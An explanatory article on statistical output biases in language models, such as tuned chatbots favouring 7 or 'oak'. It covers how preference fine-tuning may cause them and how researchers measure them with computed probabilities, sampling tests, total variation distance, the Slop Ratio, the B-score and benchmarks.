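# Unintended output biases from preference fine-tuning and how to detect them

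## What counts as an unintended output bias?

An unintended output bias is a systematic tendency of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to favor some answers over others in a way its developers never intended. For example, when a model is asked for a number from 1 to 10, the reply will probably be 7, and when it is asked for a tree, the reply will probably be oak. Neither reply is wrong, but 4 and birch would be equally good answers, and models seldom give them. "Bias" here has its statistical meaning, which is broader than prejudice against a group of people.

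Preference fine-tuning, the part of training in which people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, is a suspected cause of these biases. Raters might favour what is familiar, or the training procedure might turn a slight tendency into a consistent one. This is hard to test because most studies compare a finished chatbot with the raw model its developers started from, and preference fine-tuning is only one of several steps between the two.

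### From probabilities to answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. In sampling, the software running the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead.

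Sampling divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax. Suppose a model can reply only with a number from 1 to 10, each number is a single token, and the logit for 7 is 2 points above the other nine, which are tied. At temperature 1, 7 comes up about 45 percent of the time, because *e*² / (*e*² + 9) is about 0.45. At temperature 0.5, the gap doubles and 7 comes up 86 percent of the time. At temperature 2, the gap halves and the share falls to 23 percent. With the same logits, greedy decoding would return 7 every time.

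Raising the temperature does little when the gap is large. With a gap of 10 points, 7 gets 99.96 percent of the probability at temperature 1 and still gets 94 percent at temperature 2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern complains in the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* that, for tuned models in general, a higher temperature no longer produces different completions.

Two further settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable ones, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches *p*. Either can make a mild preference look stronger, so a tally of a chatbot's replies reflects both the model's own probabilities and the sampler's settings. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, separated the two by computing the probabilities directly for models whose parameters anyone can download. The paper measured bias by total variation distance (TV), the share of probability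 that would have to move to make two distributions match. For numbers from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to the distance from a uniform distribution. Tuned models already had a median distance of 0.739 without it, so the sampler contributed little at those settings.

### One request through training

Take the request "pick a number from 1 to 10" and follow it through the usual stages.

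A base model has learned only to predict the next token in text, so it treats the request as a passage to continue and might respond with the next line of a magic trick. To get a number out of base models, Ansari put two worked examples before the request. With those examples, the models spread their probability fairly widely, with a median TV of 0.190 from uniform, though 7 was already the most probable number in 11 of 16 cases. The results depend heavily on the framing. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked for a random digit and began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from a mock drum roll to "According to my calculations, the number is". The same base model produced very different distributions, one with a clear peak at 7 and another leaning heavily toward 1.

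The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. An example might pair a request for a number with the reply "7", and training on it makes that reply more likely and other replies less likely. The model learns the right format, a bare number and then a stop, but it also learns to favor whatever numbers the examples happen to contain. Samanta and colleagues found that after SFT, the 100 openings led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model could already produce.

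In preference fine-tuning, the model produces two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The answers "7" and "4" are equally good, but if the form allows no ties, the rater has to choose one anyway. *Calibrating indifference*, a forum proposal by a self-described beginner, points out that such verdicts can reward a pattern by accident. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the raters' verdicts and score any answer. They then adjust the language model toward higher-scoring answers, usually with a KL penalty that discourages it from moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If the verdicts were evenly split, neither method would directly push the model toward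 7, although the training objective may concentrate its answers anyway.

After post-training, 7 was the most probable answer in 28 of the 33 tuned cases that Ansari measured, and the median total variation distance from uniform was 0.736. These results differ greatly from those of the base models, but they reflect all of post-training, so we can't tell from them what the ratings contributed.

Some tuned models may have had no preference stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check whether the answer is right. "Tuned model" here therefore means any model that has been through post-training, whatever the stages were, so a chatbot that keeps answering 7 is not, on its own, evidence about human raters.

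### Concentration, skew and spurious correlation

Discussions of biased output often conflate concentration with skew. Concentration means that the model assigns its probability to fewer answers. Skew is a departure from a stated reference that favours particular answers. For example, swapping the labels 7 and 3 throughout a distribution changes its skew but leaves its concentration unchanged.

Two tuned models can be about equally concentrated on different outputs. When Ansari asked for a number from 1 to 30, Google's tuned Gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Alibaba's tuned Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 almost none. A theory of why tuning narrows the choice would not explain why 17 is most likely in one model and 15 in the other.

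A model's strong preferences on individual prompts can also cancel out over many prompts. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* describes a blind draw from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. OpenAI's gpt-4o, a model from 2024, put 99.7 percent of its probability on red, where a calibrated answer would be close to half. If the favoured colour changed haphazardly with the wording, the model would be overconfident each time without favouring any colour overall. However, the underlying paper, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), found stable patterns tied to the words themselves and their order, which differed from model to model.

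A spurious correlation occurs in the training signal when a feature that nobody asked for tends to go along with a higher reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as wordiness and vagueness in preference models, which developers use in place of human judges. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Such a correlation can cause a skew in the outputs. For example, if a reward model scored replies containing a 7 slightly higher, reinforcement learning would produce more 7s. But a skew toward 7 doesn't prove that there is a spurious correlation, because it could also come from the pretraining text or the SFT examples. Detecting a spurious correlation therefore requires examining the reward scores as well as the outputs.

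Mode collapse is the usual name for a model's outputs concentrating on a few answers and losing variety. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.) Papers define the term differently. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses it for cases where training to maximize expected reward leads a small set of high-reward responses to crowd out equally valid ones, so its definition includes a cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses it for cases where a model's outputs resemble one another more than the outputs of some target do. By that measure, models can also be too diverse. The second definition has the advantage of making clear that "too few answers" means too few relative to a target.

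### Biased compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the uniform distribution, in which each of ten numbers has a 10 percent chance. It is simple and exact, and it suits a request for a random number. It is less suitable for other requests, such as naming a tree, because there is no agreed list of all trees, and even with one it would be odd to require a chatbot to name the monkey puzzle as often as the oak.

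Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows what training changed, so the base model is the natural baseline for working out whether training caused a bias. But the base model is not neutral. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for an integer from 0 to 10 and found that 7 was the most common answer even before tuning, though by a much smaller margin than after. A base model's distribution also shifts with the phrasing of the prompt, so the baseline depends partly on the experimenter's choice of wording.

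Human choices are a third standard, and people don't pick numbers uniformly either. In survey data that Ansari cites, 28.4 percent of 1,770 respondents named 7 when asked for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. For 1 to 100, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) describes a YouTube channel's study of 200,000 people, who tended toward numbers containing a 7 and chose multiples of 10 least. A model that picked 7 from 0 to 9 in 28 percent of its answers would imitate people well but be a bad random number generator, so whether it succeeded would depend on whether the user was simulating survey respondents or running a raffle.

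When the user states the distribution the outputs should follow, we can identify a bias by comparing the outputs with the request, without a theory of what is natural or human. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), the prompt told the model to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 requested distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on all 15.

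Whether an answer counts as biased can depend on what it is compared with. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the request "Name a tree" eight times each, and 95 percent of all the answers were oak. That is an enormous skew compared with a uniform spread over the hundreds of familiar trees. The skew is smaller compared with people, since 31 percent of respondents in an older study of US undergraduates also gave oak first. It may mostly exaggerate a preference that base models already have. Across Parikh's 96 categories, the base models he examined ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates 56 to 68 percent of the time, where chance would give 17 percent. Oak is also a correct answer to the request, so there is no bias if the request is the only standard.

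For countries, the comparison with humans gives the opposite result. Two-thirds of the undergraduates named their own country, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and their most common choice made up only 31 percent. The models therefore look more varied than people, though their answers are still heavily skewed by a uniform standard. The human figure is also a doubtful target, because a language model has no home country.

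### Why arbitrary choices make a clean test

Developers often want a model to concentrate on one answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, an assistant should put all its probability on Canberra, even if many people in its training text think it's Sydney. West and Potts contrast such questions with tasks that call for a distribution of answers, such as random numbers or rock-paper-scissors, where a tendency to converge on one response is a handicap. For an ordinary question, a drop in variety may just mean that the model got better. Even in a story, the opening a tuned model keeps using might be a better one.

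In an arbitrary choice, the request gives no reason to prefer any valid option, so answer quality can explain little of a model's preference for one. If the request is to pick a number, for example, 7 is no better an answer than 4. Ansari treats this as a matter of calibration, in which a model with no reason to favour an option should spread its probability across all of them. Any remaining preference must come from the pretraining text, the examples, the ratings or the training procedure. The options are also few enough to list and count exactly.

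An unexplained lean, such as always answering 7 when asked to pick a number, has diagnostic value because it is a trace of training, even if it does no harm. A 7 serves someone who needs a number once, and "pick a number" doesn't strictly ask for randomness. That a single reply seems fine also helps explain why such leans persist. *Calibrating indifference* notes that only the whole distribution of outputs can show whether a model is choosing evenly, and a rater who sees one pair of replies has nothing to penalize. *Generative AI mode collapse* similarly observes that tuning improves the default answer each user sees, while the loss of variety shows up only across many outputs.

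No real request is perfectly arbitrary, though a request to pick a number comes close. When someone asks for a tree, a familiar example may serve them better than an obscure one, so some of the preference for oak could be justified. A request for a character's name in a story is even less arbitrary, because the name has to suit the person, the place and the period.

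## How is a skew detected, with and without access to the probabilities?

To detect a skew, researchers find out how likely the model is to give each answer and compare those probabilities with a reference such as the uniform distribution. If the model's parameters are public, they can calculate the probabilities directly. With a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through its developer's interface, they often have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Counting easily reveals a large skew, but it can miss a small one or make a model with no skew look skewed.

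### Calculating the probabilities

Ansari used requests for a random integer between 1 and N, with N ranging from 5 to 100, and calculated the probability that the model writes each integer and nothing else.

The probability of a sequence of tokens is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying the result by the probability that the model then stops gives the probability of a complete answer. Since a model can write the same number in more than one way, the last step is to add up the spellings:

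P(n) = Σ over spellings v of [P(v₁ | prompt) × P(v₂ | prompt, v₁) × …] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Suppose a model writes each digit as a separate token. After the request, the token "1" has a probability of 0.30. After writing "1", the model stops with probability 0.10 and continues with "7" with probability 0.60. After "17", it stops with probability 0.95. The answer 1 therefore has a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, and the answer 17 has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.171. If we left out the stopping step, we would give the answer 1 a probability of 0.30, which also includes 17 and every other number that starts with 1.

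Spelling matters because most models have different tokens for "17" with and without a leading space. Which one is more likely depends on whether the prompt ends in the middle of a line or at the start of the model's turn. Ansari added the two probabilities, so if the spaced version in the example had a probability of 0.02, the total for 17 would be 0.191. A researcher who scored only one version would get a plausible but wrong distribution and couldn't detect the mistake from the output.

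The method still makes two approximations. A model can write "1" and then "7" even when its vocabulary has a single token for "17". Ansari didn't score these unusual spellings, so each P(n) is a lower bound. The method also counts a line break as a stop, which suits a base model completing a list of questions and answers. A chat model might write "17", start a new line and continue, and the method would still count the answer as a bare number. Ansari didn't test how much this changes the results.

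Adding P(n) over all the integers gives the valid mass, the probability that the model gives an answer in the requested form at all. Dividing each P(n) by the valid mass gives the distribution over integers among valid answers:

valid mass = P(1) + P(2) + … + P(N)

P(n | valid) = P(n) / valid mass

For numbers up to 100, with two spellings each, the procedure takes no more than 200 short runs of the model, and the results have no sampling error.

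To check the method, Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small tuned model from Alibaba, for a number from 1 to 30 and sampled 5,000 replies at a temperature of 0.7. The valid mass was 0.1504 by calculation and 0.1442 by sampling. The most common answer was 15 by both methods, with a calculated probability of 0.579 and a sampled one of 0.587. The total variation distance (TV) from uniform was 0.7075 by calculation and 0.7280 by sampling, a gap Ansari attributes to the tendency of samples to overstate the distance. Only about 720 replies were valid, so the sampled distribution was also noisier than a sample of 5,000 would suggest. The two methods agree well, but the check covers one model in one setting and could have missed an error in handling another model's tokens.

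### Where the calculation can mislead

A chat model often writes a few words before the number. When Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B for a bare number, the most likely first token was "Sure", with probability 0.407, and the second most likely was "Let", with probability 0.192. Greedy decoding would therefore never produce a bare number from this model, though random sampling sometimes does.

Models that reason before answering are a more extreme case. By default, Qwen3-0.6B has a 0.99965 probability of opening with a marker that begins a block of reasoning, and the valid mass at that point is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ansari closed the reasoning block in advance, so the Qwen3 results describe a mode that users wouldn't get by default. Calculating the answer distribution with reasoning left on would require averaging over all the reasoning the model might write, which is impractical, but one can easily estimate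 the distribution by sampling responses.

Starting the reply for the model solves the problem of opening words. Ansari began tuned models' replies with "Answer: " before measuring the next tokens. This also made the comparison with base models fairer, because the worked examples in the base models' prompts already showed that a number should come next. But the two kinds of model were still given different prompts, which could explain some of the measured difference.

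This method missed a clear skew in the tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct because it counts only a bare number followed by a stop. When the range was 1 to 5, the model gave the token "3" a probability of 0.797, but it almost never stopped after the number. Its valid mass stayed below 0.00005 in every setting.

The base version of the same model shows why researchers should report the valid mass next to any measure of skew. Its TV from uniform was 0.061 for numbers from 1 to 30, which would have made it the most uniform model in the study. But its valid mass was 0.027, so the TV described only the 2.7 percent of its output that consisted of a bare number. Ansari excluded any case with a valid mass below 0.10 from the main comparisons, which left the base version of OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, as the most uniform. Its TV was 0.063 and its valid mass was 0.995.

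The result can also depend on the computer, even without sampling error. Ansari ran many of the models on two machines that store numbers in different formats. The most likely integer was the same on both machines in 96.2 percent of 3,715 comparisons. Under greedy decoding, the outputs differed in 8 of 125 cases, because a tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied numbers comes first. The choice of prompt probably matters more. The calculation is exact only for the wording tested, and Ansari used one main prompt. Samanta and colleagues' experiment with 100 openings showed how far a base model's distribution can move when the wording changes.

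### Turning a distribution into a number

Suppose a model has to choose one of five equally good options. It picks the first with probability 0.48 and each of the others with probability 0.08. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies that name no option, so the valid mass is 0.80. Dividing each option's probability by 0.80 gives 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others, where a uniform distribution would give 0.2 to each.

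The TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.40. Making the distribution uniform would require moving 40 percent of the total probability from the first option to the other four. The maximum TV from uniform for N options is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.80 for five options and 0.99 for a hundred. Ansari therefore divides by that maximum when comparing ranges of different sizes.

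Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is. It is the sum of −p × ln p over the options, measured in nats. For five equally likely options it is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. For the example it is about 1.23 nats, so the entropy deficit, the difference between the two, is about 0.38 nats. With N options, the deficit ranges from zero for a uniform distribution to ln N when the model always gives the same answer.

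The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers match. Squaring each probability and adding the results gives 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. A uniform distribution would give 0.20, so two users asking this model would get the same answer twice as often as they should. The TV is also 0.40 here, but only by coincidence.

A model with two favourites shows the difference. Give two options 0.4 each and split the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other three:

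| Measure | One favourite | Two favourites | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Entropy deficit (nats) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Collision probability | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The same share of probability is misplaced in both cases, but the model with two favoured answers repeats itself less often. When the reference is uniform, none of these measures identifies the favoured answers, so a study also has to report which answers gained probability and which lost it.

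### Separating the model from the sampler

A researcher who has the probabilities can calculate how any sampler setting would change them without running the model again. Ansari stored the logits from one run and recalculated the answers under 29 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p. The recalculation has to be done at every token because the sampler applies the softmax separately at each step. Dividing the total log-probability of a two-token number by the temperature would therefore give the wrong result.

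At temperature 1, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the TV for numbers from 1 to 30, and never more than 0.082. But in one case at a lower temperature, with Qwen3-0.6B at 0.7, the same cutoff had different effects on two machines whose distributions had been nearly identical. On one machine, it raised the probability of the top answer from 0.579 to 0.799 and reduced the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. On the other, it raised the top answer's probability from 0.581 to only 0.683 and left 11 answers. Small differences in probability near the threshold determined which answers were kept, so to someone counting replies, the two machines would have appeared to run rather different models.

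### Which closed models still give probabilities?

Some developers let customers request log-probabilities, or logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. For the newest models this has become harder.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests can include logprobs only if reasoning effort is set to "none", which turns reasoning off. Logprobs are therefore available for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't support that setting.

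Google has also restricted access to logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on the company's Vertex AI service in July 2025. A user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that logprobs had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service began refusing the requests. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and a reply described it as intended behaviour for the Gemini 3 series. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

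Logprobs from a closed model may not be enough for Ansari's method. The method needs a probability for every number, however unlikely, and for stopping after it, but Gemini's feature covered only the chosen token and its top alternatives. Access can also be erratic. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that a request for the top 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. A contributor to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims that OpenAI hides information about special tokens in the probabilities it reports. This claim is unverified, but if it is right, the probability of stopping could be missing or wrong.

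### Counting answers instead

Without probabilities, the basic method is to ask the question many times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The settings should stay fixed. When the prompt lists the options, their order should change from call to call, because otherwise a preference for whichever option comes first could look like a preference for a particular answer.

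A study should also count invalid replies. If it discards them, or retries until it gets a valid one, it can't use the share of valid replies to estimate the valid mass, and it can run into the Mistral problem without noticing.

The bigger difficulty is that small samples look skewed even when the generator is perfect. Ansari notes that earlier studies typically made around 100 calls for each setting. Suppose a perfect generator draws 100 numbers from 1 to 100. Each number has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of never coming up, so about 37 of the 100 numbers will be missing. Each missing number falls short of its fair share by one percentage point, and the total shortfall equals the TV, so the perfect generator has an apparent TV of about 0.37. This falls to about 0.13 with 1,000 draws and about 0.04 with 10,000. It is also smaller when there are fewer options, at about 0.12 for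 100 draws from 1 to 10.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on an equal number of draws from a fair generator and measure the distance. Ansari did something similar to test the software, using two conventional random number generators. At 200,000 draws, their distances were 0.0040 and 0.0087, about as close to zero as can be expected from random draws.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model favors a single answer. A fair generator that picks numbers from 1 to 10 will produce 15 or more 7s in 100 draws about 7 percent of the time. A false alarm is more likely if we choose which number to test after seeing the results, because the most common of the ten will appear about 15 times on average by chance.

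It takes roughly 315 draws to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 15 percent from a fair rate of 10 percent, using a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Comparing a base model with its tuned version takes more, nearly 700 draws from each if their true rates are 10 and 15 percent, because both rates are then uncertain. Strong skews take far fewer, and ten draws are usually enough if 70 percent of a model's answers are 7.

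A chi-squared test considers all the options at once. For each option, take the difference between the observed and expected counts, square it and divide by the expected count, then add up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With ten equally likely options, the chi-squared statistic exceeds 16.9 only about 5 percent of the time. Suppose that in 100 replies, 7 comes up 15 times, five of the other numbers come up nine times each, and the remaining four come up ten times each. The statistic is 3.0, which is common for a fair generator. If 7 comes up 28 times and every other number eight times, the statistic is 36, which a fair generator would very rarely produce.

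As a rule of thumb, the expected count for each option should be at least five, which means at least 500 draws for numbers from 1 to 100. Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of the skew. With enough draws, the test will detect a skew too small to matter, so a report should give the total variation distance (TV) or the raw frequencies alongside the test result.

### Collisions between names

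Names are harder to test than numbers because there is no fixed list of options and no obvious expected count for each. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, avoid this problem by asking how often two characters share a name. They call their measure the Slop Ratio, after "slop", a slang term for formulaic machine-written text. If name i appears cᵢ times among N named characters, then

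Slop Ratio = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

This ratio is the probability that two different characters, drawn at random from the collection, have the same name. If three of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other five all have different names, the ratio is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.09. It is zero when every name is different and one when every character has the same name.

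Subtracting one in each factor avoids counting a character as a collision with itself, which matters in small samples. For 100 fair draws from 1 to 100, summing the squares of the observed frequencies would give about 0.02 on average, twice the true collision probability. The Slop Ratio averages the correct value of 0.01, so it avoids the upward bias of a sampled TV, though any one estimate can still be off by chance.

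The researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models, in four languages, to compare ways of reducing repetition. When the models chose names freely, the average ratio was about 0.073, so roughly one pair of characters in 14 shared a name. The ratio was 0.038 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.188 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The reciprocal of the ratio is the number of equally used names that would produce the same rate of repetition, which is about five for Flash Lite.

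The ratio can be computed without a list of overused names, which helps because the favourites vary between languages. The 50 most common names in one language had an average overlap of only 0.094 with those in another, where 1 means identical lists. The ratio can be split into a known part, which covers collisions involving names that made up at least 2 percent of the model's characters when it chose freely, and an emergent part, which covers the rest. The split is useful after someone bans the familiar names, because a fall in the known part could otherwise hide a rise in the emergent part.

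The result still depends on what counts as a name. In their main analysis, Mozo Quesada and colleagues treated Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, though a reader might well notice the repeated first name. They excluded characters known only by a role, such as "the detective". Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in 12 percent of its stories, and its baseline ratio was based on about 30 characters, so they left the model out of the averages. As with the Mistral base model, the measure covered only a small part of the output.

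The Slop Ratio measures concentration, so a model that overused Elara would get the same score as one that overused Elias to the same extent. We also need an outside reference to call the concentration excessive, because people's names repeat too.

### Letting the model see its earlier answers

Another approach compares the model with itself. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and then 30 times in a row within one conversation, where the model could see its previous answers. The B-score of an answer is the difference between its two frequencies:

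B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 7 about 70 percent of the time. When asked repeatedly within one conversation, it gave each of the ten digits close to 10 percent of the time. The B-score for 7, which is the difference between these two rates, was about 0.6. This suggests that the model overused 7 but could correct for it when its earlier answers were in its context.

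The researchers wrote 36 questions on nine topics. For each topic, one question asked for a random choice, one for a preference, one for an easy fact and one for a hard fact. They repeated the procedure ten times on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and shuffled the options in each prompt. On random-choice questions, the average frequency of GPT-4o's top answer fell from 0.77 in separate conversations to 0.29 in a continuous one. On preference questions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.68. Across the eight models, the average B-score of the top answer was 0.41 for random choices and 0.27 for preferences.

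Vo and colleagues interpret a high B-score as bias and a score near zero, where the model keeps giving the same answer, as a sign of a real preference. The second interpretation is doubtful. When asked to vote for Trump or Biden in an imaginary election, GPT-4o kept choosing Biden with its earlier answers in view, which gave a B-score of zero. But repeating an earlier answer is a reasonable response to a question about preferences, whatever produced the first answer, so a skew that came from training could also score near zero. An unbiased model can score near zero too, so the score is uninformative without the answer frequencies.

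The comparison for random choices also has a problem, because answers within one conversation aren't independent. A model could go through the digits 0 to 9 in order three times, and each digit would make up exactly 10 percent of the 30 answers, even though every answer after the first few would be predictable. The continuous conversation therefore shows that a model can balance a list, which is a different skill from making one fair choice.

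The B-score comes out slightly too high when researchers calculate it for the top answer. In 30 draws from four equally likely options, the most common answer will make up about 34 percent of the total by chance. Comparing that with an even 25 percent would give an unbiased generator a B-score of about 0.09. The reported average of 0.41 is far above that, but a score of 0.1 from a single run would mean little.

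The method needs neither probabilities nor a correct distribution chosen in advance. Vo and colleagues also used it to flag answers that might be wrong. On standard benchmarks, adding the B-score to other checks improved decisions about which answers to accept, by 2.9 percentage points according to the paper's introduction and 4.8 according to its results section.

### Testing many distributions at once

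A model that fails to pick evenly from ten digits may do better or worse on other kinds of randomness. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tests models on 448 tasks with known target distributions. Some tasks name the distribution, such as a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events, and ask for a draw from it. Others describe a situation, such as an inspector counting faulty components, and leave the model to work out the distribution. Other tasks involve imitating the random output of Python programs, shuffling lists, and simulating computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the tasks, and people wrote the other 50.

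For each task, the researchers made 100 independent calls at temperature 1, with reasoning turned off. They compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test takes each possible value in order and compares the share of answers at or below it in the two samples. The largest difference determines the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. A model passes a task if the p-value is at least 0.0001, and its score is the share of tasks it passes:

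KS@N = (number of tasks with p ≥ 0.0001) / (total number of tasks)

With 100 answers taken from each model, the best model score was 32.64 percent, from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super. GPT-4o scored 23.90 percent, GPT-5.4 15.18 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.70 percent. An ordinary random number generator scored 100 percent.

These low scores are striking because the test is lenient. With 100 answers, a model fails only if the cumulative shares differ by about 22 percentage points somewhere. For example, a model might pick 7 from the numbers 1 to 10 with probability 0.30 and divide the rest evenly. It would answer 6 or lower about 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a fair generator. The model would usually pass despite that 13-point gap, although a chi-squared test on the same 100 answers would easily detect the skew. A model that passes a task may therefore still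 have a favourite number, though failing is good evidence of a serious mismatch.

Small samples make the test even more lenient. Every model scored 100 percent at N = 1, since almost any single answer is plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.76 percent at N = 2, 76.66 percent at N = 10 and 4.70 percent at N = 100. The model's behaviour was the same throughout, but larger samples made its skew easier to detect. At N = 10, even a model that gave the same mid-range answer every time could pass.

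The shuffling tasks can also miss a skew. To apply a test designed for single numbers, the researchers converted each shuffled list into a code and used only its first value, which records which item came first. A model that chose the first item fairly but always left the others in the same order would pass. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still both scored zero on these tasks.

Asking for several answers at once often changes the result. When Abaskohi and colleagues requested ten values per call on the text and code tasks, the scores of Nemotron-3 Super and the much smaller OLMo-3 7B each rose by about 17 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-1B's fell by about one point. As with the B-score, when a model's earlier values are in its context, it can spread out the later ones. Results from lists therefore don't show what a user will get when they ask for only one answer.

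For Llama-3.2-1B, whose parameters are public, the researchers also compared the sampled answers with the model's probabilities on two tasks. The two matched closely for both the base and tuned versions, so the errors were already present before sampling. The paper is less clear about what tuning did. Its text describes small improvements in the pass rate across three pairs of base and tuned models, but its tables show the Llama pass rate on the text and code tasks falling from 11.3 percent for the base model to 2.8 percent for the tuned version.

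## Which numbers do tuned models favour?

When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, most tuned models favour 7. On longer ranges, the favourite varies by model, but most models leave out much the same numbers. The most precise evidence comes from Ansari, who calculated the full distribution for base and tuned versions of the same models.

### Fifteen pairs of models

The table shows 15 pairs for the range 1 to 30. It lists the total variation (TV) distance from a uniform distribution, the most probable number, and the probability of 17, which would be about 3 percent if all the numbers were equally likely.

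| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Top number, base | Top number, tuned | Probability of 17, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 | 3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 7% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 | 9% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 | 4% → 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 4% → 7% |
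| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 18% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 | 3% → 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 4% → 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 | 20% → 96% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 | 8% → 23% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 | 8% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 | 15% → 0% |
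| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 6% → 7% |

Every tuned model was less uniform than its base model, but the size of the change varied widely. Gemma-3-4b's distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum for a distribution over 30 numbers. The distance for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model from Hugging Face, rose only from 0.145 to 0.260. It was still closer to uniform than five of the base models, so a moderate skew doesn't prove that a model has been tuned.

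If tuning had no consistent effect and the pairs were independent, all 15 would move in the same direction about once in 16,000 tries. The pairs aren't independent, though. Eight are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and three are versions of Meta's Llama, and a developer probably reuses data and methods from one version to the next. If we count each of the five developers once, the same agreement would happen by chance one time in 16. The size of most of the changes is better evidence than the number of pairs that agree.

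Tuning changed the most likely number in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The tuned Gemma-3-4b chose 17 almost every time, although its base model gave 17 slightly less probability than a uniform choice would. In Qwen3-1.7B, 17 was the base model's most likely number, but the tuned model almost never chose it.

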